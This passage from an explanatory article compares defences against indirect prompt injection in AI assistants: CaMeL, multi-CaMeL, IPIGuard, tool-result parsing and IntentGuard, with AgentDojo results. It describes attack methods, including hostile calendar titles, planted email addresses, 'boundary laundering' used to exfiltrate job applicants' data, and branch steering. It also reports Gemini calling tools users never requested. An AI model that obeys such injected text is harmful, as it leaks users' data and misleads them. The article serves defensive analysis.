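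In the third assistant, no model with tools reads the titles. The software gives each event to a separate model without tools, which must answer in a fixed format, such as a start time, an end time and one of five categories. The software rejects any answer that doesn't fit and assembles the list itself. This is the map-reduce pattern, named after a method of splitting a large computation among many machines. Each model receives only one event, so a hostile title can affect only its own entry. The attacker could still make his event look like a doctor's appointment at nine, but he could do that without prompt injection by sending an ordinary invitation with that title and time.

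| Assistant | Can the title trigger an extra action? | What the attacker can falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes, with any tool | The whole list |
| Plan fixed in advance | No | The whole list and the rest of the email |
| One model without tools per event, answering in a set form | No | The entry for his own event |

The third assistant is the safest, but Anna gets a list of times and categories without the meeting titles. The software could copy the titles into the email without any model reading them, which would make the list useful again. But Anna would then receive the attacker's sentence, and her own assistant might read it.

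If one model without tools reads all of Tuesday's events together, the attacker can falsify entries other than his own. For example, he could move a job interview to the afternoon, because the false time would still be in a valid format.

Two other patterns suit narrower jobs. In the action-selector pattern, the model turns a request into one of a fixed set of commands and never receives the result. An assistant built this way can switch on a lamp without interference from a calendar title, but it can't answer a question about the calendar. In the context-minimisation pattern, the software removes the user's words from the context after turning them into a query. This helps if the user has pasted in text from a malicious website without noticing what it contained.

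### How CaMeL tracks where a value came from

The remaining two patterns lead to CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which proposes dividing the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading them.

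DeepMind's researchers found a gap in this arrangement. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with their example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but an attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the assistant sends the document there. Checking the answer's format doesn't help, because the attacker's address is also a valid email address.

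CaMeL closes this gap by keeping track of where each value came from:

1. The privileged model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted version of the Python programming language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. If the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as a variable.
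4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others carries their labels along.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules and allows or refuses the call.

For the Tuesday request, the program might look like this:

```
events = read_calendar("Tuesday")
meetings = quarantined_model("List these meetings", events)
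anna = find_contact("Anna")
send_email(recipient=anna, body=meetings)
```

The attacker's title is in `events`, so `meetings` is labeled untrusted. Because the address comes from the user's contacts, a rule that emails may go only to trusted addresses allows this email. In Bob's case, the address came from the notes, so the same rule would stop the email or make the assistant ask the user first.

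The labels that record who may read each piece of data protect the contents of messages. Suppose the user asks the assistant to answer an email from the attacker. A hidden instruction in the email might make the quarantined model slip private details into the reply, perhaps in invisible characters. If those details came from another message that the attacker isn't allowed to read, the interpreter can refuse to send the reply.

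Rules of this kind can also interrupt legitimate requests. If Anna is not a guest at all of Tuesday's meetings, a strict rule would make the assistant ask the user to approve something the user has just requested. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that somebody has to write and maintain the rules, and that users may tire of approving exceptions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself.

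CaMeL does not ensure that the list is correct. It would send Anna a false list because her address is trusted and the tool call is in the program.

A further problem is that CaMeL checks its rules as the program runs. A plan may send Anna a message and then fail at the next step, and nobody can unsend the message. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check before anything runs. Their software turns the program into a map of every state it could reach and tests it against rules such as

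AG(call_send_direct_msg ⇒ recipient_trusted)

AG means "in every state on every path", so the rule requires a trusted recipient for every direct message the program could send. If the plan breaks a rule, the software describes the failure to the privileged model, which tries to write a better plan. Some facts, such as exactly who may read a value, are known only when the program runs, so CaMeL still has to check them then. The map also simplifies loops, and the software may reject a few safe plans.

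### AgentDojo, the shared benchmark

Researchers have tested most of these designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, Slack, travel and banking tasks. The assistant gets a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and calls tools that return made-up emails, files or web pages. The researchers plant an instruction in one of the results and check whether the assistant carries it out.

The benchmark has 97 user tasks. The larger version also has 35 goals for the attacker, and combines each task with every goal in the same setting:

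(40 × 14) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 949 cases

Researchers usually report the share of attacks that succeed and the share of tasks the assistant completes when it is not under attack. A defence that refused every request would stop every attack, but the assistant would complete no tasks.

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) reports newer tests. Ilia Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and this paper, so the tests are not fully independent. They are particularly relevant to Gemini because they use an orchestrator that gives work to specialised agents, as Gemini did in early 2025.

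Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL can fail in this arrangement even if every agent uses it. In the Tuesday example, the orchestrator would receive the list from the Calendar agent as an untrusted variable. It might then send the Email agent the message "Send this list to Anna", followed by the list. The Email agent treats the whole message as a request from its user, so its privileged model reads the hostile title as part of a trusted instruction. The researchers call this boundary laundering and used it to make an agent email job applicants' data to an outsider.

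Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, has two channels between agents. One holds the instruction, which must not depend on anything a tool returned. The other holds variables, with their labels, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. They split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and measured how often attacks succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
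| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and adaptive attackers in a large competition found ways into every leading model tested. CaMeL's design is a stronger argument for it than the zeros in the table, because the privileged model never receives the untrusted text and so can't follow instructions hidden there.

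The loss of usefulness was clearest on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment. Applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. None of these tests included rules about where data may go, so the results reflect the effect of separating planning from reading, but not the refusals that a full set of rules would add.

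*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences that only filter the data or add a warning to the prompt. The delay could annoy someone waiting for an assistant to speak, even if it would hardly matter while the assistant was working through a spreadsheet.

### Three alternatives to CaMeL

*IPIGUARD* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also makes the assistant plan before it reads untrusted content. The plan is a graph in which each point is a tool call and each arrow shows that one call needs another's result. The model can leave a value blank, such as a meeting time, and fill it in later. It can also add calls while it works, but only calls that read information, so an injected instruction can't add a payment or a deletion.

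That still leaves attacks that use a tool already in the plan. If the user wants to pay a bill and the attacker wants a payment to himself, both need the same tool. IPIGuard therefore prompts the model to answer any instruction it finds in the data with a new tool call, then reports that call as completed without running it. The model continues as if the attacker's request had been handled, and fills in the right account for the user's payment. In tests, most of the protection came from keeping the plan fixed, which cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 27.19% to 4.77%. Adding the simulated calls lowered it to 0.64%.

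On a phone, the exception for reading is riskier than An and colleagues acknowledge. They treat visiting a website chosen by the attacker as harmless, although AgentDojo counts it as a successful attack. Nassi and colleagues used such a visit to steal meeting titles. A phone assistant with this design would need to treat opening a web page as a way of sending data out.

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) proposes filtering what a tool returns. Before the call, the model states which data it expects, in what format and within what limits, for example a date written as year, month and day. After the call, a model extracts only that data. A long email that the user wants summarised won't fit such a format, so a second step gives the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the model has to remove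 the words that prompted the call.

This design offers no guarantee, because a model still has to handle the hostile text correctly in both steps. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that it doesn't stop false values. If a search for a doctor's email address finds one planted by an attacker, the address passes because it has the expected format.

*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes IntentGuard, a system that lets the model read everything but makes it list the instructions it intends to follow, once when it begins to reason and again before it answers. Software then compares each listed instruction with the untrusted data. If it finds a close match, it either asks the user or masks that part of the data and runs the model again. An email that contains instructions, such as a professor's notes on how to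 submit homework, causes no alarm unless the model lists them among those it intends to follow.

IntentGuard depends on the model accurately listing the instructions it intends to follow. In one test, the model carried out 10.9% of the instructions without listing them.

All three teams used AgentDojo, though with different models and versions of the benchmark:

| Design | Model and attack | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed without an attack, before and after |
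|---|---|---|---|
| IPIGuard | GPT-4o-mini, strongest fixed attack | 27.19% → 0.64% | 68.04% → 67.01% |
| Tool-result parsing | gpt-oss-120b, strongest fixed attack | 26.45% → 0.53% | 61.86% → 48.45% |
| Tool-result parsing | Qwen3-32B, strongest fixed attack | 29.82% → 0.11% | 83.51% → 45.36% |
| IntentGuard | Qwen3-32B, fixed attack | 46.8% → 4.3% | 77.3% → 77.3% |
| IntentGuard | Qwen3-32B, strongest adaptive attack | 72.3% → 9.2% | 77.3% → 77.3% |

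IPIGuard looks like the best compromise among these defenses. It reduced the average success rate across four kinds of attack from 13.16% to 0.69%, although it roughly doubled the tokens used per task and the time taken, from about 7 seconds to 14. Tool-result parsing stopped slightly more attacks, but it made Qwen3-32B fail nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise complete, which is probably too many for a product. IntentGuard let more attacks through but did not reduce the number of tasks completed.

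The 9.2% should not count against IntentGuard in this comparison, because the attacker in that test used another language model to keep rewriting the injected instruction until it worked, while the other two teams used fixed texts. Makers' own tests have shown that a defence can do much worse once the attacker adapts to it, so the figures below 1% may make those defences look stronger than they are.

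### What AgentDojo leaves out

AgentDojo mostly checks whether the assistant called a tool it shouldn't have. An assistant could have an attack success rate of 0% and still email Anna a false list. An and colleagues leave out attacks that change only the text of an answer, arguing that they seldom lead to concrete actions. This exclusion is reasonable for an agent that only moves money and files, but on a phone it leaves out some of the most troubling results, such as the fake diagnosis read aloud to a user and the message that Gemini falsely attributed to a manager.

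Kang and colleagues raise the same objection, that designs like CaMeL offer little protection if the attacker only wants to put misinformation or a phishing link in a summary. IntentGuard can help if the attacker has to tell the model to write the false statement, but it has no instruction to trace if the invitation's title falsely says that the meeting has moved to another building.

The benchmark's data is also text, with no photographs, screenshots or camera input, and it doesn't cover listening to answers while driving. Each case tests one user task, whereas most of the demonstrations against Gemini needed a second message, such as "thanks". A design that keeps the hostile title away from the planner during the first request could still fail at the second message if the planner then gets the whole conversation, including an answer that quotes the title.

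Peters-Gill and colleagues advise keeping text from untrusted data out of an agent's later contexts. The planner could still handle "move the second one to Thursday" by referring to a stored list of events it can't read, but it would have trouble with "cancel the one that sounds boring", which depends on the events' text.

### Requests that can't be planned in advance

A fixed plan works badly when the assistant has to read something before it can know what to do. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the failed tasks under CaMeL to this problem. An ordinary agent can try another tool when it finds unexpected data, but one running a fixed program can follow only the paths already in it. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued without adjusting for the change.

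Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that for an email and calendar assistant, the choice and order of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data. A plan can contain a loop or a condition. For example, a plan to put the books from a course syllabus in a shopping cart can include a step that searches the shop for each listed book and adds it, even if the number of books isn't known in advance. An attacker could add a book to the list, but could not add a payment or an email to the plan. Their claim seems right for most of what people ask a phone assistant to do.

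However, conditions in the user's request give the attacker some influence. Suppose the user says, "If I'm busy at three, tell Anna I can't come; otherwise tell her I'll be there." The attacker can choose the message by sending an invitation for three o'clock. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a failure, since both messages were in the user's plan. Makers should still be careful about programs with a harmful branch.

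Requests such as "do whatever this email asks" are the hard cases. An and colleagues say that users should avoid them, because once a user has told the assistant to act on outside text, an attacker's instruction looks like part of the user's request. Kang and colleagues would require the user to mark the email as trusted first. Both approaches burden people who want an assistant so that they don't have to read the email. An agent that works through an app's screen has a similar problem at every step, because it chooses each tap based on what the previous tap brought up.

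Stronger models should reduce some of the performance loss because they write better plans, and the smaller losses for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 support this. But better planning can't help when the plan depends on information in the email.

### Keeping the labels attached

CaMeL's labels last only as long as the data stays in software that preserves them. In Apple's example, an attacker's text is stored with a timer. If the timer app keeps only the words, the assistant loses the record that they came from a stranger. The same could happen with a note, a saved fact about the user or a file that has passed through another company's app.

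Multi-CaMeL keeps labels attached between agents only when one agent gives work to another in a strict hierarchy. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory and communication between agents as equals for future work. A cautious maker could treat everything another app returns as untrusted. That would be safe, but the assistant would ask for confirmation more often because it could no longer distinguish the user's own notes from a stranger's.

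Even CaMeL's interpreter can miss the influence of untrusted content on a value. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" only if a stranger's email contains a certain word. The interpreter may label the "yes" as trusted because it is part of the program, although the stranger determined whether the variable was set. Multi-CaMeL inherits this fault. Developers can in principle repair it because it is in the software, unlike a language model's unreliability in identifying the source of text.

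### Pictures and the screen

With images, the protection these designs offer doesn't depend on how well the attacker has hidden the instruction. A sentence that appears only when the picture is scaled down, or a change in the pixels that contains no words, may take over the quarantined model, but that model has no tools, and the interpreter labels whatever it returns as untrusted.

The maker then has to keep every picture away from the planner, including those the user supplies. In Google's example, a user photographs a travel brochure and asks for a similar tour on Expedia. The photograph is untrusted even though she took it, because a stranger wrote the words in it. A safer assistant would plan from her spoken sentence, have the quarantined model return a city and a type of tour from the photograph, and search with those. A hostile brochure could then spoil the search but not reach her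 email.

Assistants that work from screenshots are harder to protect, because the planner must see the screen to decide where to tap, which exposes it to every review and comment shown there. IntentGuard avoids this planning problem, but it traces instructions by matching text, and Kang and colleagues leave models that read images to future work.

### Have phone makers adopted such a design?

It is unclear whether any released phone assistant uses such a design. Google has the expertise, since its researchers developed CaMeL and one of its employees helped write *Design Patterns*. But Gemini did not reliably keep planning separate from untrusted text when Yair attacked it in the summer of 2025, or when Miggo did in research published the following January. In both cases, a stranger's words led the assistant to call tools the user hadn't asked for.

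Google's policy engine has rules on the order in which Gemini may call its tools, and these could provide some of the same protection. For example, they could block Gemini from opening a web address after reading an invitation, whatever the invitation said, unless the user had asked for a web page.

Apple's division of work between phone and server would also suit a design with two models. Willison points out that the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's device, while a larger one in the cloud does the planning. The cloud model would receive the request to send Anna a list, but not the meetings. Apple says Siri AI's tools and its index of the user's content already work on the phone, but that doesn't establish which text reaches the model that chooses the tools.
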